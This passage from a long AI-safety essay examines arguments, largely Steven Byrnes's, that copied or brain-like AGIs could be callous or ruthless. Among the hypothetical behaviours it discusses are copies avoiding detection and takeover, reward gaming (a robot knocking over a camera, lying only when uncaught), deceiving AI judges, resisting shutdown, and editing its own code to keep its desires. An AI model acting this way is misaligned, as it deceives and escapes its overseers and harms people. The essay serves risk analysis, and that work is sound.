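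Copying does make one kind of policing easier. Catching one callous copy is strong evidence against all the others, whereas catching a human thief is almost no evidence against his neighbours. An owner who still had control could then switch off all the copies at once. A clever callous mind would therefore have a reason to make sure none of its copies got caught early.

These restraints affect what a callous mind attempts as well as what it can get away with. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that pursue goals, unless they already had very good prospects or seeking power had very serious downsides. In a world like today's, nobody can hope to get close to such power, and trying is dangerous and rules out a quiet life. A callous mind that would have settled for embezzlement as one person among millions might attempt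 much more if it had millions of copies.

Bargaining wouldn't necessarily protect people either. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that agreements tend to work when both sides benefit or each can destroy the other. When one human group has been far more powerful than another, the weaker group has usually suffered.

### Ten developers, ten draws

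Several companies might each build a brain-like AGI and copy it. If ten developers make independent draws, each with a 4.5% chance of producing a callous system, the chance that at least one system is callous is 1 − 0.955^10, or about 37%. That is roughly eight times the risk from a single draw. But the chance that most of the ten are callous is less than one in 600,000.

Whether ten draws are more dangerous than one depends on what a single callous system could do among nine decent ones. Suppose a callous system with no rivals would always cause a disaster. One draw then carries a 4.5% risk. With ten draws, the chance of at least one callous system is 37%, and the risk of disaster is that figure multiplied by the chance that the decent systems fail to contain the callous ones. The two risks are equal when that chance of failure is about 12%, so ten developers are safer than one only if decent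 systems contain callous ones more than about 88% of the time.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that many AGIs would probably be safer than one. In their example, only 10% of AGIs have values aligned with humanity's. They would rather people face a large population of AGIs, a tenth of which are certainly on their side, than a single superintelligence with a 10% chance of being on their side. In the large population, people would at least have some advocates and could join coalitions, as small countries do. But this argument depends on the low starting figure. At 10%, drawing ten AGIs independently instead of one raises the chance of having at least one ally from 10% to 65%. If 95.5% of draws are decent, the first will probably be an ally, and extra draws mostly add chances of an enemy.

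Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work out when a rival could defend itself. In their simplest model, the first AGI wins if its attack takes less time to prepare than the second AGI's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. Suppose an attack takes six days to prepare and a defence takes three. A rival that starts two days after the leader will be ready on day five, in time to stop the attack, but one that starts 60 days after will be too late. With a lag that long, only the first AGI matters, so the ten developers amount to one draw and the risk is back to 4.5%. But the model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can. A decent leader might hold back, which would give a callous latecomer the chance to attack.

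Rivals might go to war even when they are evenly matched. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), 65% of the basic games between language models ended in war. Adding players raised this to 81%, while letting the players communicate lowered it to 42.5%. When the models knew that a game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. These results come only from games, but they don't support the idea that more rivals automatically means more restraint.

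Decent AIs may also have to follow stricter rules than dangerous ones. A forum post, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, notes that a defensive AI that obeyed its owners would have to stay within the law, so it might not be allowed to stop a dangerous one. People could also lose power even if no single AI prevailed over the others. Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that many competing AIs could take power from humanity as permanently as a single AI could.

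The 37% figure depends on the ten draws being independent, which they probably wouldn't be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Question difficulty explained little of this.

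Training a new model by the same method doesn't produce an independent draw either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of two models that differed only in their random training seed correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

Mistakes about sentences aren't the same as callousness, and these models learned from much of the same text. But developers of brain-like AGI would probably read the same neuroscience papers, and if the papers missed a circuit that sympathy needs, all ten AGIs might lack it. As the correlation between the AGIs increases, the chance that at least one is callous falls from 37% towards 4.5%, and the chance that all ten are callous rises from almost zero towards 4.5%. If all ten were callous, there would be no decent rival to contain them.

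### Is "well-behaved" good enough?

Under Minai's bounded alignment, an AGI's behaviour need only be almost always acceptable, as a well-behaved person's is. That standard seems sensible for one agent among many different ones, since we let people drive, teach and perform surgery without proof that they will never do anything terrible.

Societies can manage if most people behave well and there is some means of dealing with the rest. But if a million AGIs are copies of one mind, nearly all of them may behave badly together, so engineers need to be far more certain that this mind will behave well than anyone needs to be about a new neighbour. To reduce the risk of copying a callous mind to one in 10,000, they would need a process that produces callous minds 450 times less often than they occur among humans.

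The phrase "almost always" in Minai's standard is also a problem. Suppose a million agents each make 100 decisions a day and 99.99% of those decisions are acceptable, which leaves about 10,000 unacceptable ones a day. If the agents are all different, the bad decisions will be scattered, and courts, insurers and apologies can deal with most of them. Copies with the same weakness could have the same average, and so each meet Minai's standard, but behave perfectly for months and then make a million bad decisions on the afternoon of a stock-market crash.

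Minai has a partial answer. He expects millions or billions of "extremely diverse" agents, each changing as it learns from its own experience, rather than a million copies of one mind. If he is right, a population of AGIs would be much more like a human one, and his standard would be more reasonable. But he also expects minds to be easy to replicate, and companies would find copying one mind cheaper than building many different ones.

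Minai also asks whether engineers could use only a few well-understood designs, like animal species. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), he recommends designing AGIs to be cooperative by nature, "dogs, not wolves". A few designs would be easier to study than millions. But if there were five, and each independently had a 4.5% chance of being callous, the chance that at least one was callous would be about 21%. That design might account for a fifth of all AGIs. Minai's suggestion therefore works best if engineers understand their designs much better than parents understand a newborn.

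### A good draw is copied just as faithfully

The same numbers also give reason for hope, because there is a 95.5% chance that none of the million identical copies is callous. No city has ever had a police force or parliament with no callous members. Copying could also make rare goodness common. No hospital could hire a whole staff of people who would give a kidney to a stranger, but it could run a thousand copies of an equally generous AGI. A population of decent AGIs might also help people check the next AGI's values.

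This reply is right about callousness, but other faults can be dangerous too, as the ordinary men who shot the Jews of Józefów showed. A mind might be kind but easily led, or honest but unable to admit a mistake. If there were ten such faults, each with an independent 4.5% chance, a single draw would have a 37% chance of having at least one, the same as for ten developers. People have different faults, so they can often correct each other. Every copy of one mind would start with the same faults, so if that mind were gullible, a copy that asked the others for advice would be consulting equally gullible minds.

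Even so, many people might accept these odds if they could replace a callous mind with a new one. A million callous copies might prevent that, so the makers would need to screen the mind before copying it.

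## Why the default design may fall outside the human range

The odds for copied minds all started from an estimate that 4.5% of people have psychopathy. That figure is relevant only if an AGI is like a person picked at random from humanity, and Byrnes thinks it wouldn't be. The human genome gives nearly everyone the same innate drives in different strengths. An AGI's drives would come from programmers, who could leave out most of the human ones and add others that no animal has ever had.

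### Three groups of drives

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the drives that programmers could give an AGI into three groups:

- drives that an AGI needs in order to become intelligent, such as curiosity;
- all the other human drives, including hunger, disgust, awe and the social instincts;
- drives that programmers invent, such as one for increasing a company's bank balance or designing a better solar cell.

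An AGI would need curiosity because it starts out knowing nothing, not even that exploring is useful. Game-playing AIs made little progress on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that seldom gives points, until researchers rewarded them for finding something new. But an AGI with only curiosity might study the shapes of clouds forever and never notice that people exist. Byrnes therefore suspects that it would also need a drive to pay attention to people, language and technology. Newborn babies seem to have something similar, since the brainstem draws their attention to faces and speech.

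Both drives might matter only early in training. An experienced AGI working on solar cells would have learned that looking for surprises helps, so it would keep looking for them without a built-in reward.

Byrnes expects developers to give an AGI the drives it needs for intelligence, add some they invent, and leave out the other human drives. Nobody knows how the brain produces sympathy or guilt, and he thinks an AGI would work without them, so developers in a hurry would leave them until later. By then they might have little time to work out the brain circuits involved, which could turn out to be very messy.

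Invented drives are much easier. Byrnes says a machine-learning researcher asked for an AI that increases a bank balance would almost certainly put the balance in the reward function. The AI would do its job for a while, then become clever enough to find other ways of raising the balance, such as borrowing money or hacking the bank's website.

This forecast is about what people will do, and it could be wrong. An AGI that robs banks would be bad for business, and companies would pay a lot for one that their customers could trust. Byrnes hopes that developers will try to build a trustworthy AGI. But he says that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that makes an AGI want what its supervisor wants, and that drives that sound harmless may turn out to be harmful.

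Early behaviour might not reveal the mistake either. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes argues that one brain-like learning method with 1,000 different reward functions could produce 1,000 very different sets of desires. The resulting AGIs might still act alike for some time, because money, knowledge and allies are useful for almost any goal. A developer who watched one study hard and cooperate with colleagues would learn very little about what it wanted.

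### Whether intelligence needs social drives

Byrnes's forecast would fail if an AGI couldn't become intelligent without social instincts, because developers would then have to include them. Jilk and his colleagues suggested in 2017 that intelligence might require them. Byrnes answers with examples of capable people whose social instincts are unusual, including a couple of people with psychopathy he has known very well. They understood language, science and themselves, and they carried out elaborate plans. An AI that could do everything they did would count as an AGI.

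Autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and S.M. (the woman without an amygdala) also have general intelligence, though their social drives differ from the average and from one another's. Byrnes guesses that people with typical social instincts are slightly underrepresented among the most brilliant scientists.

These examples show that intelligence doesn't require the usual mixture of social instincts, but they don't show that it can develop without any. Many autistic people care deeply about others. Byrnes notes that people with psychopathy would still rather manipulate people than toys. Most of them also learned to talk from adults with ordinary social instincts.

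Some evidence points the other way. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and causes, but far better on social tasks, such as copying a demonstration or following someone's gaze. If human intelligence depends on learning from other people, a mind with no interest in people might never develop it.

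But someone can be interested in people without caring about them, as a con man is. Byrnes thinks engineers could easily give an AGI this interest with a program that detects human speech and rewards the AGI for listening to it. Social drives may well help intelligence develop, but the evidence is for the drives that make children watch and copy others, not the ones that make them share.

Without those other drives, an AGI could understand ethics and have no reason to act on it. Byrnes asks readers to imagine being told that they really ought to put pebbles in their ears. They would ask why, and "because there aren't any in there" wouldn't persuade them. An AGI with no social instincts would react to every moral argument in the same way. Similarly, people with psychopathy can answer quiz questions about honour and justice correctly, but the answers don't motivate them.

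### A cortex with no goals

Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the handheld-computer company Palm and then turned to neuroscience, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar picture of the brain. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, he has set up a non-profit project to turn his theory of the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, into a new kind of AI.

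In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins devotes a chapter to arguing that machine intelligence doesn't threaten human survival. *Nothing to worry about in AGI* summarises the reasons he gave in a conversation with Harris, who was much more worried. Hawkins argued that the neocortex builds models of the world, such as what a coffee cup feels like or what a traffic signal means, while the urges for food, sex and safety come from older parts of the brain. Machines will have only the brain parts that people give them, and Hawkins would give them the neocortex.

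Byrnes agrees with nearly all of this. In his paraphrase of Hawkins, a cortex on its own is like a map lying on a table, which has no goals and does nothing dangerous. But it also does nothing useful until engineers attach something that plays the part of the Steering Subsystem, so safety depends on the two together. Byrnes complains that Hawkins says little about how to design that second part.

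Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins writes that the neocortex has no goals or values, but he also describes "we", the intelligent selves in the neocortex, as hoping for a better future that the brutish old brain could ruin. If the neocortex has no goals, that hope must come from the old brain too.

Hawkins is right that greed and the fear of death wouldn't appear in a machine by themselves, but neither would sympathy, which on Byrnes's account comes from the same evolutionarily old parts of the brain. Leaving those parts out would remove both the motives people fear and the ones they rely on, and engineers would replace them with goals of their own choosing.

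### From impressive feats to ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes argues that such an AGI would be ruthless by default. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Byrnes told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that "sociopath" is an intuition, not a technical term.

He begins by noting that an AI that acted at random would no more found a company than a clod of earth would. If building a company takes 100 decisions, and only one option in ten is good each time, the chance of getting all 100 right by luck is 1 in 10^100. So if an AI can build companies or invent new sciences, something must explain how it finds the right actions.

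Byrnes thinks that in practice only imitation or search can explain an AI's abilities. An AI that imitates does what it has learned skilled people do, while one that searches looks for actions that would achieve its goal. Planning is a search through imagined futures. Learning from reward has a similar effect over time, because the system keeps whatever has worked. Brain-like AGI would plan and learn from reward, as people do, so its abilities would come mainly from search.

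A search finds whatever scores highest, and harm to people affects the result only if it affects the score. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, illustrated this with a toy robot that pushes boxes to a finish line while a person stands by with a stop button. If delivering the boxes earns 10 points and there is a 20% chance that the person will press the button first, the robot earns 8 points on average by going around him and 10 by rolling over him.

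The programmers might deduct 5 points whenever a camera records an injury. Rolling over the person now earns only 5, so the robot goes around him. But if it can knock over the camera first, rolling over him earns 10 again. Byrnes thinks programmers' good intentions generally go wrong in this way when they are turned into rewards and penalties. An AI penalized for lying is really penalized only when it gets caught, and one rewarded for making someone happy has a reason to drug him.

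Weak systems already behave a little like this. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) collected dozens of examples. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. It didn't hurt or deceive anyone. These cases are good evidence that search finds ways to score well without doing the intended task, but only indirect evidence of what a much more capable system would do to people.

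Humans also search for outcomes, but most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to the social instincts evolution gave them, which make other people's feelings part of their reward. He therefore concludes only that search produces ruthlessness when nothing in the reward function works against it, and he thinks there is probably a way to counter it in an AGI.

Byrnes's argument therefore combines a claim about algorithms with the forecast about developers. The claim about algorithms is much stronger. If an AGI is good at getting what it wants, and people's welfare isn't among the things it wants, it will treat people as means. Byrnes is less convincing in expecting every superintelligence to be like this, because that depends on what thousands of engineers will do.

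### Could something else prevent it?

One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that a planning system scores its own picture of the world, not the world itself. It could therefore value something it has learned to recognise, such as loyalty or keeping a promise. But the commenter acknowledged that a long enough search may find plans that the AI scores as loyal but that aren't. Any agent that works well in the real world has to avoid this kind of error, so research that makes AGIs more capable might also make their loyalty more reliable.

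Another commenter thought Byrnes had made human kindness seem too special. The commenter argued that evolution favoured people whom others would accept as allies, and that because people are good at spotting false friends, the easiest way to seem trustworthy was to be trustworthy. Developers could create a similar pressure, on this view, by rewarding AGIs that other, equally capable AIs judge to be honest.

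Byrnes replied that evolution and developers select different things. Over many generations, evolution selected reward functions that produced good allies. Developers normally write one reward function and let the AI learn whatever behaviour earns the reward. If judges give the reward, the AI can earn it just by convincing them.

The commenter doubted that anyone could keep this up, because living with two stories is exhausting. Byrnes thinks it exhausts only people who feel bad about lying. Keeping two stories apart is easy, and viewers do it whenever they discuss a television character and then the actor who plays her. He is probably right about the mental effort. Whether judges could still catch the AI depends on how well they can see what it is thinking, which has little to do with human friendship.

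### Compared with a human psychopath

Crable suggests in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a University of Southern California article, that AI is sociopathic by nature because it feels nothing for anyone. Human sociopaths are at least restrained by fear of what might happen to them, and AI may lack even that. The comparison below is with a ruthless AI of the kind Byrnes expects.

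| | Person with psychopathy | Ruthless AI |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | Little or none | None |
| Interest in people | Wants company, sex, admiration or amusement | Only as help or hindrance |
| Lying | Often habitual, sometimes for tiny gains | When it is useful |
| Self-control | Often poor | As good as its planning |
| Fear of pain and punishment | Often weak | None, unless engineers add it |
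| Satisfaction | Gets tired, bored or full | Depends on the goal, and may never come |
| Body | One, which sleeps and ages | None, or many |

Fear is a less important difference than Crable implies. David Lykken found in 1957 that a group of psychopathic offenders were unusually bad at learning to avoid electric shocks, so fear doesn't restrain all such people very well. And an AI could avoid being switched off without fearing death, because it couldn't finish its work afterwards. But a person who is afraid of prison will usually give up a crime that looks too risky, while an AI with many copies might accept the loss of one if that helped the rest.

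The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and Kingson Man proposed in 2019 that engineers could give a machine something to lose by building in variables that represent its own health and having it keep them in balance. That would add a limit that humans have, but protecting itself wouldn't make an AI kind, and a ruthless AI might be more dangerous if it had a body to protect. Damasio recognises this, and says that an empathic AI must also act as if harm to others were happening to itself.

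Poor self-control matters more. Many people with psychopathy wreck their own plans by acting on impulse, telling pointless lies or picking fights, and this is often how others find them out. A ruthless AI would have no reason to do any of this. It might get an unremarkable score on Hare's checklist, where eight of the 20 items concern features such as charm, lying, manipulation and lack of empathy. An AI that scored the maximum of 2 on each of those items and zero on the rest, which concern things such as impulsiveness, sexual behaviour and a criminal past, would have 16 points. The usual threshold is 30.

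The default design is therefore better described as outside the human range than as in a tail of it. The AI might have as little concern for others as a few people do, but no human combines that indifference with perfect patience, no need for company and an innate desire to raise a bank balance. Even the most callous people get hungry, want to be admired and want to avoid prison, and these motives make them easier to predict and bargain with.

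*an anthropomorphic ai dilemma* explains why those ordinary wants are so useful. People usually understand each other by relying on what they share. A coffee cup means much the same to you as to me, so I can make sense of what you do with it. But the same goal or idea can have quite different implications in a mind that otherwise has little in common with mine. From experience with callous people, we can guess that a ruthless AI might flatter us and lie, but not what it would find worth lying about or when it would stop.

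### A defence of anthropomorphism

Jacob Cannell, an entrepreneur who writes about AI and the brain, has argued at length to Byrnes that researchers worry too much about anthropomorphism. He says an AGI is by definition a system that thinks, which puts it in a class with humans and almost nothing else. He also believes that brains are close to the physical limits of efficiency, so he expects engineers who want the same abilities to end up with a similar design.

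Cannell thinks human motives are simpler than Byrnes does, and that much of what people do comes from curiosity and a general drive for empowerment, which means keeping as many options open as possible. A baby wants to control her arms, then discovers that her parents' moods affect her life and learns to control those too. In Cannell's view, the desire for status grows out of this drive. Any capable AGI would need the same general drives, he thinks, and so would share much of human motivation even if no one copied it from humans.

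In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes replies that people often do what preserves their options without knowing why. A quick-tempered man may benefit from his reputation because others learn not to provoke him, but he doesn't lose his temper to earn that reputation. A built-in drive explains his outbursts better than calculation does. Byrnes makes a similar point about the fear of heights.

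Byrnes and Cannell both expect successful AGIs to learn in roughly the way brains do, but they disagree about what those AGIs will end up wanting. Cannell agrees with Byrnes that sympathy has some innate basis, and that engineers would need to reverse-engineer it and test it in simulations. He also accepts that an AGI with only curiosity and a drive for empowerment would be unsafe, since plenty of people are ambitious and care about nobody else.

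If Cannell is right, the default AGI would have more in common with people than Byrnes expects, but mostly in its curiosity and its pursuit of power. Those similarities would make it somewhat easier to predict, but not safer. An AGI with those motives but no sympathy and no body would still be unlike any person who has lived.

### Why language models are mostly not ruthless

In Byrnes's essay, a fictional optimist points out that almost no mind anyone has met, human or AI, is a ruthless sociopath, and asks why the next one would be different.

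Byrnes answers that each mind comes from some process rather than a random draw, so past minds are a guide only to new ones that come from a similar process. People get their values from a reward function that includes social instincts, and language models get theirs initially from human writing. A brain-like AGI of the default design would have neither source.

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text by many people. The model writes by outputting its predictions, so if it can predict what a patient doctor would write next, it can write like one. The same is true of bullies and salesmen. Developers then train it towards one character, a helpful assistant. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of Anthropic set out this account in 2026 as the "persona selection model".

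In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) found some support for it inside the models. They had several models play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. The main difference in that activity was how closely a character resembled the usual assistant. A similar pattern existed before any assistant training, when it was associated with human roles such as consultant and coach. So the assistant seems to be partly made from descriptions of helpful people in the training text.

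Language models also learn villainous characters from their training text. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to a set of unrelated test questions about a fifth of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the training examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a security class. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) traced the effect to a pattern of internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". In the original training text, this pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's usual behaviour.

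Roshni Lulla, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told Crable that chatbots took on psychopathic personas with very little prompting and often went further than she had asked. Prompts for extreme kindness only made them neutral. The idea that a model takes on a single character may also be too simple. Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026) quotes a remark that persona selection is "far less clean" than many people believed early in the year, and that a normally helpful model can be deeply misaligned in certain domains.

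Even so, a language model that goes wrong in this way usually resembles somebody in human writing. Herd similarly argues that agents built on language models are more humanlike than the pure goal-maximisers of older AI theory. A brain-like AGI would not draw its behaviour from human characters in this way. It could learn exactly how kind people behave by reading every novel, but that knowledge would not motivate it to be kind.

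People can't imitate the way language models do. Predicting somebody's words doesn't make you say them, because hearing a sentence involves sound, while saying it requires commands to the tongue and throat. A boy who copies his older brother does so because he finds it rewarding, often since he wants his brother's approval. An AGI with no such reward would copy a kind person only when that was useful.

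### When language models learn from reward

The two mechanisms are no longer entirely separate, because developers also train language models by reward, for example for writing a program that runs or getting a mathematical answer right. Several commenters told Byrnes that this weakens his contrast, since an AI that began with human character might keep it while learning to pursue goals.

Byrnes told Liron Shapira that this reward training adds only a little search for outcomes to what a model has learned by imitation. He cited research in which the answers that a reward-trained model got right on its first try were usually among the first thousand attempts of the same model without that training. Picking one attempt from a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, since 2^10 is roughly 1,000. Getting those 100 business decisions right would take about 332 bits. In his view, learning from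 human text supplies hundreds or thousands of bits, and reward adds only a few.

That evidence is already becoming outdated. Byrnes admitted that papers from outside the leading companies may miss their best methods, and reward training has become more important. Language models have also become much more capable since he made the argument in February 2026.

Byrnes expects reward to play a much larger part if AIs ever make discoveries entirely by themselves. If millions of language models were sealed in a box for centuries with no new human writing, they would have to keep revising their knowledge to invent one science and build others on it, and they would need some way to choose which changes to keep. Errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right. They could instead keep whatever produced results, but Byrnes thinks that standard would slowly replace the kindness they had learned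 from people. He doubts that language models could make such discoveries at all, but thinks they would become ruthless if they did.

One commenter put the chance of getting "nice AIs" above 50%, because developers could keep training a model's character as it learned. The model might also judge new ideas by the values it already had, as people do. Byrnes hasn't shown that this would fail. His strongest reason for doubt is that a model's judgment of its own character could drift along with the character.

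He described results that would count against his view. He would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company skipped human text, trained a model by reward alone from a random start, and got one that wasn't ruthless. He would probably also feel confused if a model was still kind after so much reward training that its reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, learned by reward from a random start, but chess gives it no chance to be kind, so it doesn't test his view.

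## Where an AGI with copied human social drives would land

Suppose a company waits until neuroscientists understand human social instincts, then copies them into its AGI. Byrnes is more hopeful about this route than about the alternatives he knows of. But he thinks such an AGI would almost certainly be far outside the human range in some respects. The copy would probably be incomplete. The AGI wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human community, it would think much faster than people do, and it might have a much larger brain.

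### An incomplete copy

Byrnes set out his theory of sympathy in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). In his account, when a girl sees her friend cry, simple detectors in her brainstem react to the face and voice and switch on a signal that means, roughly, "another person". For a fraction of a second, this signal makes her brain ignore her own bodily sensations, and her brainstem treats any feeling her cortex produces as her friend's. A sad feeling acts as a small punishment, and comforting the friend brings relief.

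Byrnes is confident about the detectors but much less sure of the later steps, and he can only guess where in the brain the "another person" signal is. Engineers working from a theory like this could easily leave something out.

People feel bad when they are told that a friend is suffering, even though their brainstem can't see or hear her. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains a similar puzzle, which is why people stay afraid of a spider after they close their eyes. He thinks that besides detecting spiders by sight, the brain learns what tends to go with them, and that this learned prediction sets off real fear even when you only think about one. An AGI that had the detectors but not these predictions would be upset by a crying child on its camera, and could stop being upset by switching the camera off.

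Copying sympathy without the other social drives would cause a similar problem, since sympathy can also make people look away from suffering. Byrnes thinks people often keep looking because they want to be compassionate people, because they are too worried to ignore it, or because they love the person who is suffering. An AGI with sympathy alone would lack most of these reasons to keep looking, but it would still have the usual reason to look away.

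Byrnes hopes that 20% of the circuitry might account for 80% of human social behaviour. Even if he is right, the missing 20% of behaviour would probably be skewed towards unusual situations, because researchers would tend to find the circuits that affect everyday life first. They might miss a circuit that matters mainly in a war or when someone holds great power.

### No body and no neighbours

If people understand other people's feelings partly through their own, an AGI that has never been tired or in pain will have little basis for doing the same. Engineers could give it humanlike emotions, or they could let it watch videos until it learns to predict people's emotions, then find those concepts inside it and label them by hand. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes leans towards labelling, but says that either method would benefit from a detailed model of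 human emotions and moods, which nobody has.

A body also affects what a mind learns. A commenter on Byrnes's *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023) pointed out that someone born small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people. Genes for a slight build could therefore make a person more anxious without changing any innate drive. Similarly, an AGI could have the same drives as an average human and still grow up less cautious than any human, because nobody could hit it.

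Byrnes thinks an AGI could develop sympathy by watching videos, but not a wish for approval, because nobody in a video reacts to the AGI. On his theory, sympathy without that wish might lead a powerful mind to put everyone on heroin drips. To develop both, the AGI would have to spend time with live people.

### A thousand times faster

Computer chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons. Byrnes calculates that even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running many calculations at once, an AGI could think 1,000 times faster than a person and get through 20 years of experience in about a week. He says the true speedup could be much lower, or even higher.

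At that speed, an hour's conversation with a person would feel like six weeks. If someone took ten seconds to answer a question, the AGI would wait what felt like nearly three hours. A thousand hours of conversation would take six weeks of real time, while the rest of its childhood would take one week. Ten copies could shorten this by talking to ten people at once and merging what they learned, but a company racing its rivals would still be tempted to skip most of the conversation.

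Byrnes suspects that watching people could replace much of this contact. He cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that adults in most societies rarely teach children directly. But those children also live with the people they watch, who feed them, scold them and laugh at their jokes.

The effects of a larger brain are harder to predict, but a smarter mind would be less likely to keep feelings based on a mistake. Byrnes once thought people enjoy sharing their hobbies partly because they wrongly assume that others have the same tastes. A very intelligent AGI would soon notice the error, and the enjoyment might then disappear. He now suspects that the pleasure comes from some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, in which case it would be more likely to last.

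### Which beings would get its sympathy

Newly hatched chicks approach things that have a head and neck in the right arrangement. Lorenzi and Vallortigara (2021) describe experiments in which this preference extended to simple face-like drawings and photographs of people. This crude rule works in a farmyard, where the first face a chick sees usually belongs to a hen.

Human detectors had a similar advantage for most of history, when almost anything with a human face and voice was a human. But many of the people an AGI dealt with might appear only as text. Even a person on camera would look almost motionless to a mind running 1,000 times faster, since a one-second smile would seem to last about 17 minutes. A detector tuned to ordinary human movement would miss the smile unless engineers ran the detector at human speed.

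Engineers could probably build better detectors than the brainstem's, and software can already recognise human speech. But detecting a person isn't enough to produce sympathy. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which one person can fail to sympathise with another who is suffering:

- She isn't thinking about him.
- She sees him but doesn't feel that he is a person, perhaps because he seems like a machine.
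- She regards him as an enemy.
- He seems unimportant, which weakens her sympathy without removing it.
- She thinks he is fine.

An AGI might be especially prone to several of these. A user who seems to take hours to reply might not seem like a person to it. Someone trying to switch the AGI off might seem like an enemy, and one person among eight billion might seem unimportant. Because sympathy can be painful, the AGI would also have a motive to see people in these ways, as humans sometimes do.

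Sympathy can also extend too far. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and tried to help it. Byrnes considers this a mistake. An AGI might find it even easier to sympathise with machines, because its own copies would think at its speed and share many of its memories. If it felt the loyalty to a million copies that people feel to their neighbours, it would see humans as foreigners.

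### What a loving family can and can't do

A popular suggestion is to raise the AGI in a loving human family. Jilk and his colleagues suggested this in 2017, but for an AGI that already had human drives. Byrnes agrees it would probably work for such an AGI, though he doubts it would be practical or necessary. He thinks it would fail for an AGI without those drives.

Yudkowsky explained why in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from a television show he had heard about, in which a captain pulls off the lever that lets an alien ship pass through asteroids and takes it back to his own ship, where it still works. A real lever does nothing without the machinery it was attached to. Yudkowsky thinks a kind or strict upbringing is such a lever. We notice it because it differs between families, and we overlook the machinery inside the child because nearly every child has it.

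That machinery is complicated. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense the cold and connect it to the fur. Yudkowsky argues that, by the same logic, an AI that is always kind should be easier to build than one that becomes kind only if its parents are. Children also do more than copy what surrounds them. Those who grow up hearing a jumble of languages turn it into a new language with a proper grammar.

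People have tried raising chimpanzees like human children. Pet chimpanzees often wear clothes and eat at the table until they become too large and dangerous to keep. Travis, a chimpanzee who had lived in a Connecticut home since infancy, mauled his owner's friend in 2009.

Freeman and Ross (2014), in *The impact of atypical early histories on pet or performer chimpanzees*, observed 60 chimpanzees in zoos and sanctuaries for 1,385 hours. Those that had spent their first four years mainly with other chimpanzees groomed their companions 8.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for those that had spent those years mainly with people. The second group had only six animals, and dealers usually take pet chimpanzees from their mothers soon after birth, which could itself do harm. Still, growing up with people seems to have made these chimpanzees worse at living with chimpanzees, without making them safe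 to live with people. An AGI with human drives might have the same trouble if it grew up among videos and copies of itself.

### How long an upbringing lasts

Even with the right drives, the AGI might not stay as its makers raised it, because it would keep learning. *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* contrasts the view that children form habits and keep them for life with the view that people keep adjusting to whatever they find rewarding in their present surroundings. On the second view, a boy who is polite at home may be rude once he leaves.

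Byrnes thinks the second account is mostly right. Parents may praise a child a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing. But a child who enjoys defiant thoughts might have 3,000 of them a day, each one rewarding. Byrnes allows for exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias.

Twin research gives him partial support. *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes* (2009) reports that family influences these attitudes in adolescence, but that a sizeable genetic influence appears in the early twenties among people who have left home. A German study, *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, instead found that influences that twins share only with each other had a negligible effect on authoritarian attitudes in adolescence and a larger one later, while genetic variation stayed fairly constant. Both studies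 are about political attitudes, so they don't show whether kindness wears off.

Thinking faster than humans would probably make an AGI's childhood less important. If it went through a 20-year childhood in a week and then worked for a year at the same speed, it would gain about another 1,000 years of experience. Its childhood would then be only about 2% of its life, and its makers couldn't control what it experienced afterward.

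An AGI's upbringing could matter more than a person's does, because the AGI might do something irreversible while it still had the desires from its upbringing, or edit its own code to keep them. Its owners could also preserve those desires by repeatedly restarting it from a saved copy, but it would then lose whatever it had learned on the job.

### The search for an average man

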